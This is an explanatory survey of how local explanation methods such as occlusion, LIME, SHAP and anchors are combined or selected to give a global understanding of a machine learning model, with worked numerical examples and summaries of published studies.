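# Measuring how well a model is understood from explanations of its single predictions

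## Local explanations and the step to understanding a whole model

A trained machine learning model is a function from inputs to outputs. For example, it might take in a film review and return the probability that the review is favourable. The function is not written by hand but fitted to examples by a training procedure. A large neural network has millions or billions of fitted numbers, so reading them reveals little about why a given input produced a given output. Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to make such models intelligible to people. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), which reviewed more than 50 surveys of the field, distinguishes local explanations, which concern one prediction, such as why the model labelled a particular image a car, from global explanations, which concern how the model as a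 whole behaves over its entire range of inputs.

Most explanation methods are local, but their users usually want to understand the model globally, so they generalise from explanations of single predictions. In *Unpacking black-box models*, Zewe (2022) describes a typical case, in which someone sees that a method has highlighted "memorable" or "charming" in a favourable film review and concludes that positive words in general push the model towards a favourable verdict. The highlighted review is not enough to establish whether this is true.

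### Why people want general knowledge of a model

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, argue that several common uses of local explanations depend on general claims. One such use is finding spurious cues. For example, if most of the COVID-19 images in a set of chest X-rays came from one hospital and carried its watermark, a model could reach high accuracy by detecting the watermark. The claim that the model relies on the watermark is about how it would treat any image that has one. Similarly, if gender weighed heavily in one loan decision, there is reason to suspect discrimination, but establishing bias requires looking at a population of applicants. A doctor who hopes to learn a new sign of early cancer from an unusually accurate model also needs a sign that will hold for future patients.

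The best-documented cases come from debugging. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It got 94.0% of held-out posts right, but an explanation of a single prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, accuracy fell to 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A second version, trained without many such words, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the new pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by the original test accuracy would have picked the version that generalized less well.

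In another experiment, the same researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with the influential image regions highlighted. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Ten local explanations had thus led nearly all the students to a correct general claim about the model. However, few models of practical interest behave as uniformly as this one. On 60 further images, it based its predictions on snow regardless of the animal's colour or pose, so almost any sample of its predictions would have led to the same conclusion.

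### Forms of local explanation

The highlighted words and image regions in these cases come from *attributions*. An attribution is a number given to an input feature (a word, a pixel region, a column in a table) for its contribution to one output. For example, if a model predicts that a patient has flu, sneezing and headache may get positive numbers, and the absence of fatigue may get a negative one.

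A *rationale* presents a subset of the input, without numbers, as the reason for the output. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, mention an early method of this kind, in which a separately trained generator extracts a piece of the text that leads to much the same decision as the whole. A *counterfactual* is a changed version of the input, used to see what the model would do with it. It serves as an explanation when a small change switches the output. Li and colleagues' own procedure, which deletes the fewest words needed to flip a model's decision, comes close to this.

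Large language models can provide another kind of local explanation, the *self-explanation*, in which the model gives its own account in words of why it answered as it did. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) write that self-explanations are appealing because anyone can read a paragraph of prose, and because attribution methods require a lot of computation on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But they also give reasons to doubt these explanations. The model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer, and asking for an explanation can change the answer.

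*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal definition meant to cover all local explanations. Given a model f and an input x, a local explanation is a simpler function g that approximates f for inputs near x. Some attribution methods fit this definition exactly, but a prose explanation fits it only if a reader can use it to predict the model's outputs on nearby inputs.

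### How occlusion, LIME and SHAP compute a score

Many attribution methods remove parts of the input and observe how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 published methods that do this and showed that they differ in three choices: how they remove a feature (for example, by deleting it, setting it to zero or averaging over values it might have had), which quantity they track, and how they summarize the results as one number per feature. A method has to summarize because an input with d features has 2^d subsets, too many for anyone to read.

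Occlusion condenses in the simplest way. It removes one feature from the full input, runs the model again and takes the difference:

attribution of i = f(all features) − f(all features except i)

This needs only one extra run of the model per feature. It also ignores everything the feature might do in other company.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced with the newsgroup and husky experiments, fits a small linear model around the input. For a text, it first produces many variants by deleting random sets of words, and runs the original model on each. It then gives every variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original text. Finally it looks for a linear function g of the words' presence or absence, restricted to a small number of words, that makes the weighted squared error

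Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible over the variants z. The coefficients of g are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that such a fit describes the model near one input only: a feature may matter there and not in general, or the reverse.

SHAP takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. The calculation starts from a base value, the model's average output when it has no information about the input, and adds the features one at a time. Each addition moves the output by some amount. Because that amount usually depends on which features are already present, SHAP averages it over every possible order. Written as a sum over all sets S of the other features, the attribution of feature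 i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is simply the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Since most models cannot run on half an input, the method fills the gaps by averaging the output over values that the missing features could take, and in practice it works from a sample of subsets.

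Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. First, the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and the base value. Second, an absent feature gets zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its attribution does not fall. LIME with its usual weights does not guarantee all three.

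### A worked example: "not good"

A hypothetical sentiment scorer gives 0.5 to an empty text, 0.9 to "good", 0.4 to "not" and 0.1 to "not good". These four scores fully describe its behavior on these two words, so we can check each explanation of "not good" against them. Removing a word here means deleting it from the text.

When occlusion deletes "good" from "not good", the score rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so "good" gets 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. Deleting "not" instead raises the score to 0.9, so "not" gets 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

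A word's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it, taken over the two possible orders. Adding "good" first raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9, a change of +0.40. Adding it after "not" lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.1, a change of −0.30, so its average is +0.05. For "not", the changes are −0.10 when it comes first and −0.80 when it comes after "good", with an average of −0.45. The two attributions sum to −0.40, which is the change in score from the empty text (0.5) to "not good" (0.1).

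LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the texts. If a text's weight halves with each missing word and LIME fits its line to all four texts, "good" gets a coefficient of about −0.07.

| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum (actual change: −0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word added alone to the empty text | +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Occlusion | −0.30 | −0.80 | −1.10 |
| Shapley values | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
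| LIME, weight halved per missing word | −0.07 | −0.57 | −0.63 |

The same word, in the same text and under the same scorer, counts as strongly positive, strongly negative or nearly irrelevant depending on the method. None of these results is an arithmetic error. Covert and colleagues showed that LIME's fitting problem yields all of these attributions under different weights. LIME reproduces the Shapley value of +0.05 here if the four texts have equal weights. It reproduces occlusion if the empty text has no weight, and gives each word's effect on its own if the full text has no weight.

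The methods disagree only because "not" reverses the effect of "good". If the two words contributed independently, "not good" would score 0.5 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.80, and every method would give "good" +0.40. The actual score is 0.70 lower, and each method divides that 0.70 between the words differently. The Shapley division is principled, but it gives "good" +0.05, while adding the word to a text always changes this scorer's output by either +0.40 or −0.30.

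"Good" raises the score unless "not" is also in the text, but no single list of attributions contains that condition. Someone who has seen only one explanation can therefore easily reach a false general conclusion. From the Shapley values for "not good", they would naturally conclude that "good" hardly matters to this model. From an explanation of the one-word text "good", where all the methods give +0.40, they would naturally conclude that "good" always raises the score by 0.40. The claim that "not" lowers the score holds in every row of the table, but it takes more than one text to find that out.

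Real sentiment models behave in the same way. Li and colleagues erased single words from film-review sentences and measured how much the model's confidence in the correct label fell. In one of their networks, "best" was among the helpful words, with an average importance of 4.9 over the test sentences containing it. But its importance was −0.80 in a sentence where the reviewer said the best way to enjoy the film was to lower one's expectations, which means the model was more confident in the correct label without the word. "Bonehead" scored −0.82 in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

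### Three questions about an explanation

A local explanation can be accurate and still mislead, so researchers ask separate questions about it and use a different set of scores for each.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it, which may be worse than no account at all. They also argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Tests therefore have to intervene on the model or its inputs.

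Zhou and colleagues use "understandability" to mean whether people can grasp the pattern in a model's explanations, and illustrate it with two extremes. A complete trace of the model's computation would be perfectly correct but almost useless to a reader, while a method that gave every feature zero would be trivially easy to understand but wrong. Their ExSum framework tests how well a short general rule predicts the attributions on inputs that the rule's author has not seen.

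Simulatability tests measure how well a person or another model, called the simulator, can use explanations to predict the model's outputs on other inputs. This needs its own test because correct explanations can still lead to wrong predictions. In the sentiment scorer example, a simulator who knows the base value of 0.5 and the Shapley values for "not good" would reasonably guess 0.55 for "good" and 0.05 for "not", but the scorer gives 0.9 and 0.4. Self-explanations, on the other hand, can improve predictions even though their correctness is in doubt. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they helped other models predict every language model tested, and that for the best of these they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

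Researchers disagree about whether such a gain is also evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg are wary of inferring that an explanation is correct because it is useful. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever the model is wrong. People who use it would get better at spotting the model's errors, even though the highlighted text has no bearing on how the model decides.

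## Averaging attributions over many inputs

A single explanation of "not good" gave a misleading picture of the sentiment scorer, so an obvious remedy is to explain many inputs and combine the results. The commonest method computes SHAP values for a sample of m inputs and gives each feature j a global importance equal to its average absolute attribution:

I_j = (1/m) × Σ |φᵢⱼ|, summed over the inputs i = 1, …, m

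Here φᵢⱼ is the attribution of feature j for input i. Analysts then rank the features by I_j, usually in a bar chart. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) made this kind of summary practical for models built from decision trees, with an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values fast enough to explain a whole dataset. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) reports that scientists now often use the ranking to decide which features they can drop.

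Taking absolute values stops positive and negative attributions from cancelling, but it discards their direction. The average also hides differences between inputs. A feature with an attribution of 2 for one person in a hundred and 0 for everyone else has an importance of 0.02, so it ranks below a feature with an attribution of 0.05 for everyone. Lundberg and colleagues found cases like this in a mortality model fitted to data on 14,407 people, where some rare risk factors had a large effect.

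The signed version, (1/m) × Σ φᵢⱼ, keeps the direction but lets opposite attributions cancel, which usually makes it useless for SHAP. Each input's SHAP attributions sum to its output minus the base value, so if the base value is the average output over the same inputs, the signed averages of all the features sum to zero. If the features also vary independently, each signed average is zero, whatever the model does. Signed averages are more useful for methods that compare a word with its absence, such as the erasure scores of Li and colleagues.

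### Two models with the same importance chart

Suppose a model has two features, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. One such model outputs 1 if exactly one feature is 1, and 0 otherwise. Another outputs (a + b)/2. Both have a base value of 0.5.

In the "exactly one" model, learning a alone leaves the expected output at 0.5, because b is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning a after b moves the expected output from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. So a contributes 0 in one order and ±0.5 in the other, which averages to ±0.25. In the (a + b)/2 model, learning a raises the expected output by 0.25 if a is 1 and lowers it by 0.25 if a is 0, in either order. The same reasoning applies to b.

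| a, b | "Exactly one": output | Attributions of a, b | (a + b)/2: output | Attributions of a, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | +0.25, +0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25, −0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | +0.25, +0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25, +0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 1 | +0.25, +0.25 |

In both models, every feature has a global importance of 0.25 and a signed average of zero, so the two charts are identical. But learning that a = 1 rules out an output of 0 in the (a + b)/2 model, while it gives no information about the output in the "exactly one" model.

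Plotting each attribution against the feature's value distinguishes the models. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced these graphs as SHAP dependence plots. For (a + b)/2, the plot for a has one point at each value, −0.25 at a = 0 and +0.25 at a = 1. For "exactly one", it has two points at each value, one at −0.25 and one at +0.25. This vertical spread means that the effect of a depends on something else, and colouring the points by the value of b would show that it depends on b.

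Lundberg and colleagues also offer a numerical remedy, which splits each attribution into a main effect and interactions with each of the other features. In this example, the 0.25 is entirely a main effect for (a + b)/2 and entirely an interaction for "exactly one". The drawback is that each input then has a table of numbers instead of a list.

### When an importance of zero is misleading

A feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every input in the data and still affect the model's output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved this with a model on data points that lie on a ring. SHAP fills in missing features by running the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data, and the outputs for those combinations can cancel a real effect.

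In a smaller example that works the same way, a hypothetical model takes a temperature (low, medium or high) and a switch (off or on). Only four combinations occur in the data, equally often: low/off, medium/off, medium/on and high/on. For these, the model outputs 1 if the temperature is medium and 0 otherwise, so only the temperature matters within the data. The model outputs 4 for the two combinations that never occur, low/on and high/off.

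For the input low/off, if SHAP adds the temperature first, it pairs "low" equally with "off" and "on", and the expected output rises from 0.5 to 2, a change of +1.5. If it adds the switch first, the expected output is 1.5, and adding the temperature lowers it to 0, a change of −1.5. The two changes average to zero, so the temperature's attribution is zero, as it is for the other three inputs. The importance chart therefore gives the temperature 0 and the switch 0.5, which ranks the two in the wrong order.

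Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose fixing this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values, so that the sample includes the missing combinations. They proved that a feature with a small average after this step has little effect on the output and is safe to drop. The guarantee also covers KernelSHAP, the usual way to approximate SHAP values, no matter how poor the approximation is. In the example, shuffling raises the importance of the temperature to 0.75 but leaves the switch at 0.5, even though the switch makes no difference within the real data. A high score after shuffling therefore does not prove that a feature matters for inputs that actually occur.

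### Combining the scores of words

Text adds another difficulty, because some words occur in almost every document and others only once. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) point out in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* that local scores are noisy, so a word like "the" can reach a high total from many small errors. Dividing by the number of occurrences favours rare words, since a word that occurs once and happens to score highly keeps that score as its average.

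Their own method combines anchors, words that almost guarantee the model's decision as long as they stay in the text. It assumes that a proportion α of the anchors are genuine and that the rest are ordinary words picked up by mistake. Estimating the genuine part gives each word w the score

(1/α) × (w's share of all anchors) − (1/α − 1) × (w's share of all non-anchors)

With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, a word's score is twice its share of the anchors minus its share of the other words. If "the" makes up 3% of the anchors and 6% of the other words, it scores 0, even though it is often an anchor. If "broke" makes up 1% of the anchors and 0.1% of the other words, it scores 1.9%. A word that occurs only once, as one of 10,000 anchors, scores 0.02%.

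Mor and colleagues tried the method on two sets of tweets and two sets of Amazon reviews. For toy reviews that the model classified as genuine rather than spam, the top ten words by total count included "it", "the", "to" and "this". The top words by average included "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". The top ten by the new score included "disappointment", "broke" and "waste", but also "it". In a deletion test, which measures how far the model's confidence falls without the top words, averaging did worst, but the total count did about as well as the new score. The main evidence for preferring the new score to the count is therefore the word lists themselves.

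A further experiment supports the idea that the chosen words matter to the model. The researchers wrote short sentences containing some of these words and added each sentence to every document of the opposite class. Adding "I was a bit disappointed with this game's performance" cut accuracy by 32%, but replacing "disappointed" with "unsatisfied" reduced the drop to 2%. Across eight such sentences, accuracy fell by 32% to 62% with the chosen words and by 0% to 8% with the substitutes. The researchers picked the sentences and substitutes by hand, and did not run the same test on words from the other rankings.

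### Adding direction and reliability to the ranking

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the SHAP ranking and fits a linear regression on the top features to predict the model's outputs, not the real outcomes. This gives each of these features a coefficient with a sign and a confidence interval. The paper also reports two numbers for the whole table, fidelity and stability. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the regression reproduces. For a model that outputs categories, fidelity usually means the share of inputs on which a simpler substitute model gives the same output. Stability measures how little the coefficients change when the regression is refitted on random resamples of the same inputs, with 1 meaning no change.

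This would distinguish the two models with identical charts. The regression for (a + b)/2 has two equal positive coefficients and a fidelity of 1, while for "exactly one" both coefficients and the fidelity are 0. Kim and colleagues prove the general point with a model that depends on the square of one feature. That feature's SHAP importance can be arbitrarily large while its coefficient is zero, because high and low values have the same effect.

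They then trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on seven real datasets. On the bike-sharing data, 36% of the top features had no clear direction, and fidelity was only 0.40. On the power plant data, every top feature had a clear direction, and fidelity was 0.98. The results for California house prices show the risk of relying on fidelity alone. Fidelity was a respectable 0.78, but stability was 0.64, compared with at least 0.89 for every other dataset, and resampling changed the coefficients by about 65% of their size on average. The table is thus useful for detecting a ranking that has no simple reading, but less useful for finding the right reading, since a fidelity near zero could come from a curve, a threshold or an interaction.

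### Grouping explanations before averaging them

If a model treats different inputs in different ways, its average attribution may not describe how it treats any of them. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe a network that recognizes ships. It relied on the wheelhouse in some pictures and on the sails or the bow in others, but the average of its heatmaps highlights the centre of the image.

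Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts the explanations into groups instead of averaging them. It computes a heatmap for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. After shrinking the heatmaps to a common size, it links similar ones in a graph and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. A large gap between successive eigenvalues of a matrix built from the graph indicates how many well-separated groups there are. A person then inspects a few groups instead of thousands of heatmaps.

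Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to explanations of a classifier's predictions for photographs of horses and found four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on a source tag in the remaining two, one of portrait pictures and one of landscape pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and pasting one onto a picture of a car changed the prediction from car to horse. They also used SpRAy to find that a second model recognized aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image, which they had missed when they looked through heatmaps by hand.

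Later results are more mixed. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, obtained two clean clusters for images of the digit 0, half of them red, some of which the model classified by colour and others by shape. They also tried nine harder datasets, most of which had only eight training images in each of the smallest groups. SpRAy produced usable groups for five, sometimes only after extensive tuning. It failed, for example, on a hair-colour task where the misleading cue was the person's gender. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have found the same groups. One reason is that the analyst must choose how many clusters to look for, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls a critical decision.

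Groups can also come from knowledge of the task. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that detects whether a customer in a service chat is really a chatbot. Each part of a message is labeled with its dialogue act (what it does in the conversation, such as stating a preferred hotel area), and attributions are combined only within the same act. The resulting lists are more specific. For example, when a customer states travel needs, "any recommendations?" points to a chatbot and "my wife" to a human.

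In a test on two datasets, deleting words from these grouped lists changed the model's predictions more than deleting words from one overall list, for both classes and with both ways of combining scores (p < 0.05). This may be partly because a list made for the relevant act shares more words with the message. In a survey, 13 people preferred the EMMM report to a plain list of attributions in 69% of their 52 responses. But the report also put the explanation into sentences, so the survey cannot isolate the value of grouping.

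### Measuring how much explanations vary

Whether a single average is reasonable depends on how similar the explanations are. *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (Hill, Bone and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for this similarity, called globalness. It treats each explanation as a point in space and compares the cloud of points with an evenly filled ball using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The score is 0 if the explanations spread evenly over the ball, and it is scaled to equal 1 if the explainer gives the same explanation for every input. Shifting or rotating the whole cloud doesn't change the score, but stretching it does.

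Four explainers were almost equally faithful on images of handwritten digits, scoring 98.1 to 98.2 on a test that measures the model's accuracy as pixels are revealed, most important first. But they differed in globalness. Hill and colleagues recommend choosing the most global explainer in such a case, because each of its explanations holds for more inputs.

An experiment with artificial data shows that higher globalness is not better in itself. The data formed two equally large clusters, with a different feature deciding the class in each. SAGE, which gives one explanation for the whole dataset, often picked the wrong feature. Integrated gradients, which explains each input separately, was the most accurate, and its globalness was closest to that of the correct explanations. In real applications, the globalness of the correct explanations is unknown. A low score is therefore a reason to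 look for groups before averaging, but a high score may only mean that the explainer has hidden real differences in the model's behaviour.

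## Choosing a few local explanations that cover the model

Another approach is to show the reader a few individual explanations unchanged, rather than average them all into a single summary. Few people will read more than ten or twenty, so the selection matters. A random sample tends to repeat the model's most common behaviour and miss the rest.

### Submodular pick

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a selection method called submodular pick in the paper that introduced LIME. It starts from a matrix with one row per input and one column per feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's attribution for input i, ignoring its sign. For text, each feature then gets an importance weight:

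I_j = √(Σ Wᵢⱼ), summed over the inputs i

The coverage of a set V of chosen inputs is the total weight of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

c(V) = Σ I_j, summed over the features j with Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V

Coverage here refers to features, not inputs. The aim is to find the set of explanations with the highest coverage within a budget, the number of explanations the reader is willing to look at. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Submodular pick therefore greedily adds whichever explanation increases coverage most until it reaches the budget.

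The name comes from a property of the coverage function. Adding an explanation to a set never increases coverage by more than adding it to part of that set, because the full set may already cover some of the explanation's features. For functions like this, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage. With a budget of k explanations, the exact bound is 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k, which is 75% for a budget of two.

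Suppose the sentiment scorer that gave 0.9 to "good" and 0.1 to "not good" also responds to "dull" and "funny". The table gives occlusion attributions for four texts, in percentage points. The sizes of the attributions for "good" add up to 100, so its importance is 10.

| Text | "good" | "not" | "dull" | "funny" | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | +40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
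| "not good" | −30 | −80 | 0 | 0 | 20 (chosen) | – |
| "good, funny" | +30 | 0 | 0 | +4 | 12 | 2 |
| "not dull" | 0 | +20 | −16 | 0 | 14 | 4 (chosen) |
| Importance | 10 | 10 | 4 | 2 | | |

With a budget of two, the algorithm first picks "not good". It then picks "not dull", which adds the most coverage. The text "good" would add no coverage, because its only word is already covered. The final coverage is 24. The best pair, "good, funny" and "not dull", covers all four words for a total of 26, so greedy selection achieves 92% of the optimum.

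The example also shows a weakness of the objective, which counts a feature as covered after one appearance even if it has the opposite effect elsewhere. The greedy pair shows "good" only where it lowers the score, although it raises the score in the other two texts that contain it. The optimal pair shows "good" only where it raises the score.

Ribeiro and colleagues used a simulation to test whether the selected explanations help people judge a model. They planted ten misleading features in product reviews and trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was almost equal but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. A simulated user distrusted any planted feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest that depended less on the distrusted features. The user chose the better forest more often with submodular pick than with random selection, especially when shown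 only a few explanations.

The researchers then asked people recruited online to improve the newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting". Each person read ten explanations and marked words for deletion. The researchers retrained the classifier before showing it to new people. Over three rounds, people deleted an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random selection, and the classifiers from submodular pick were more accurate on the new web pages.

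In both experiments, the user only had to notice that the model was using a suspicious word. Covering many features suits that task, but neither experiment tested whether users understood how a word affected the predictions. Zhou and colleagues later compared submodular pick with random choice in the ExSum paper.

### GALE: are the importance weights right?

Submodular pick depends on its importance weights, which van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, put to the test. Their framework, GALE, compares the original weight with two alternatives. One is the average size of a word's attribution over the inputs where it has one. The other multiplies the original weight by a factor that is high for words whose importance is concentrated in one class. If p_cj is the share of word j's importance that comes from inputs the model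 assigns to class c, the factor is

1 − (H_j − H_min) / (H_max − H_min), where H_j = −Σ p_cj log p_cj, summed over the classes c

H_j is the entropy of the word's distribution over the classes, and H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies across all words. The factor is 1 for the most concentrated words and 0 for the most evenly spread.

Van der Linden and colleagues compared the weights by deleting words from each document in order of global weight. They used a sentiment classifier for review sentences and a classifier that assigns posts to 20 newsgroups. For both, the original weights did only slightly better than a random order, and deleting their top few words had no more effect than deleting random ones. The average and the class-based weight both did better than the original. The average worked slightly better of the two for sentiment, and the class-based weight worked better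 for the newsgroups, where a word may matter for one topic and be irrelevant to the other 19.

These results are about how words are ranked, not which sets of explanations submodular pick would choose with different weights. They may also not hold for other explainers, since averaging did worst in the deletion test that Mor and colleagues ran on anchors.

### Anchors

As the attributions for "not good" showed, a list of numbers doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed explanations that specify the inputs they apply to. An anchor is an if-then rule that almost always holds, whatever the rest of the input is. An example is "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts a favourable review".

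Two numbers describe an anchor A for an input x, and both depend on a procedure for generating variants of x:

precision(A) = the share of variants satisfying A for which the model gives the same output as for x

coverage(A) = the share of all variants that satisfy A

Coverage here refers to inputs. The earlier paper *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) instead defined coverage as how often people think they can predict the model, and precision as how often those predictions are right.

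The search for an anchor starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. At each step it keeps the ten most precise candidates, estimating their precision by running the model on sampled variants. Among the rules that reach 95% precision with high confidence, it returns the one with the greatest coverage.

Suppose the text "not good" has four equally likely variants, made by keeping or deleting each word, and a score below 0.5 counts as unfavourable. The rule "contains 'good'" has a precision of 50%, because "good" alone gets a favourable verdict. The rule "contains 'not'" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%. Requiring both words also gives a precision of 100% but reduces the coverage to 25%, so the anchor is "contains 'not'".

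A different set of variants could give a different anchor. Deleting words from "not good" never produces "not bad", so the rule could have perfect precision on those variants and still fail on "not bad". Ribeiro and colleagues instead replace words with similar words of the same part of speech, which can turn "good" into "bad" and expose the exception.

The researchers tested anchors on three datasets, about income, reoffending and loans, with three models for each. The anchors' average precision on new inputs ranged from 93% to almost 100%, compared with 66% to 81% when LIME's linear formula was applied to every new input. But the average anchor applied to only 1% to 29% of the new inputs, depending on the model and dataset. They therefore adapted submodular pick to choose the anchors that together cover the most inputs. For one model of reoffending, an average anchor covered 4.8% of the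 inputs, while ten well-chosen ones covered about half.

A study with 26 students found a similar contrast. After seeing one anchor for the income model, students chose to make a prediction for 43% of new cases and got all of them right. After seeing one LIME explanation, they made a prediction for 89% of new cases and got 68% of those right.

Anchors are less useful near a decision boundary, where almost any change to the input flips the output. The income model gave one man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and marital status, so it covers hardly anyone else.

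### Choosing local models

LIME's linear formula is itself a small model, so researchers can run it on other inputs and see where it agrees with the original model. Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020) use this in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* to select local models. Each local model has a radius and covers all inputs within that distance of the one it explains. The method chooses at most K local models that together cover as many inputs as possible, and each must match the original model on at least a share φ of the inputs it covers. This requirement applies to each local model separately, so accurate ones cannot compensate for a poor one. The problem is written as an integer program, an optimization over yes-or-no decisions that commercial software can solve.

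They tested the method on a study of Parkinson's disease with 779 participants. A random forest assigned each person to one of four patterns of disease progression or to a group without the disease. With φ = 0.9, the selected local models had 90% fidelity but covered only 40–50% of the data. Decision trees fitted to the whole dataset covered everyone, with about 70% fidelity. Out of 100 people, the local models would reproduce the forest's answer for roughly 40 and give no answer for more than half, while a tree would reproduce 70 answers and get 30 wrong. The local models are preferable only if a wrong answer is much worse than none. On the simpler question of whether a person had the disease, the decision trees did at least as well in fidelity and coverage.

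Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, dispense with the radius. In their method, a local model covers every input on which its error is within a tolerance ε, however distant that input is. The coverage of a set S of local models is

C(S, ε) = the share of inputs for which at least one model in S has an error of at most ε

ExplainReduce selects k local models to maximize coverage, to minimize the average error when using the best selected model for each input, or to maximize a weighted combination of the two. The combination gave the best overall balance. Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible value for coverage and for the combination, and at least 63% of the best possible reduction in average error. When choosing five out of 100 LIME models on four datasets, it achieved 97% to 99% of the best possible coverage on average.

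Two local models are enough to describe the sentiment scorer on texts made up of "good" and "not". In these formulas, each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent:

- 0.5 + 0.4 × good − 0.1 × not, which is exact for the empty text, "good" and "not"
- 1.2 − 0.3 × good − 0.8 × not, which is exact for "good", "not" and "not good"

With a tolerance of 0.1, each formula covers three of the four texts, and the pair covers all of them.

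Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the method with several explainers on 12 datasets, ranging in size from 2,059 cars to 266,421 simulated particle jets. About five of the 500 initial local models were often enough to match the average error of the full set on new inputs, and adding more brought little improvement. In a synthetic dataset with four clusters, each generated by a different linear rule, the selected models were close to the true rules.

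However, a small set that matches the full set of local models may still not match the original model. On census data about income, a single linear model had a lower error on new inputs than the full sets of local models did, even though it was within the tolerance for only about 60% of the data. One likely reason is that it is hard to decide which local model to use for a new input. For known inputs, ExplainReduce uses the local model with the smallest error, which requires the original model's output. For a new input, the researchers used the local model assigned to the nearest known input, which may not be the one with the smallest error.

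ExplainReduce generally matched or beat submodular pick and the integer program on both error and coverage. It took seconds, while the integer program took hundreds or thousands. The comparison somewhat favoured ExplainReduce, because ExplainReduce optimizes the quantities used to score every method. GLocalX, which merges local rules instead of selecting them, was slightly ahead on one dataset.

### The trade-off between simplicity, accuracy and coverage

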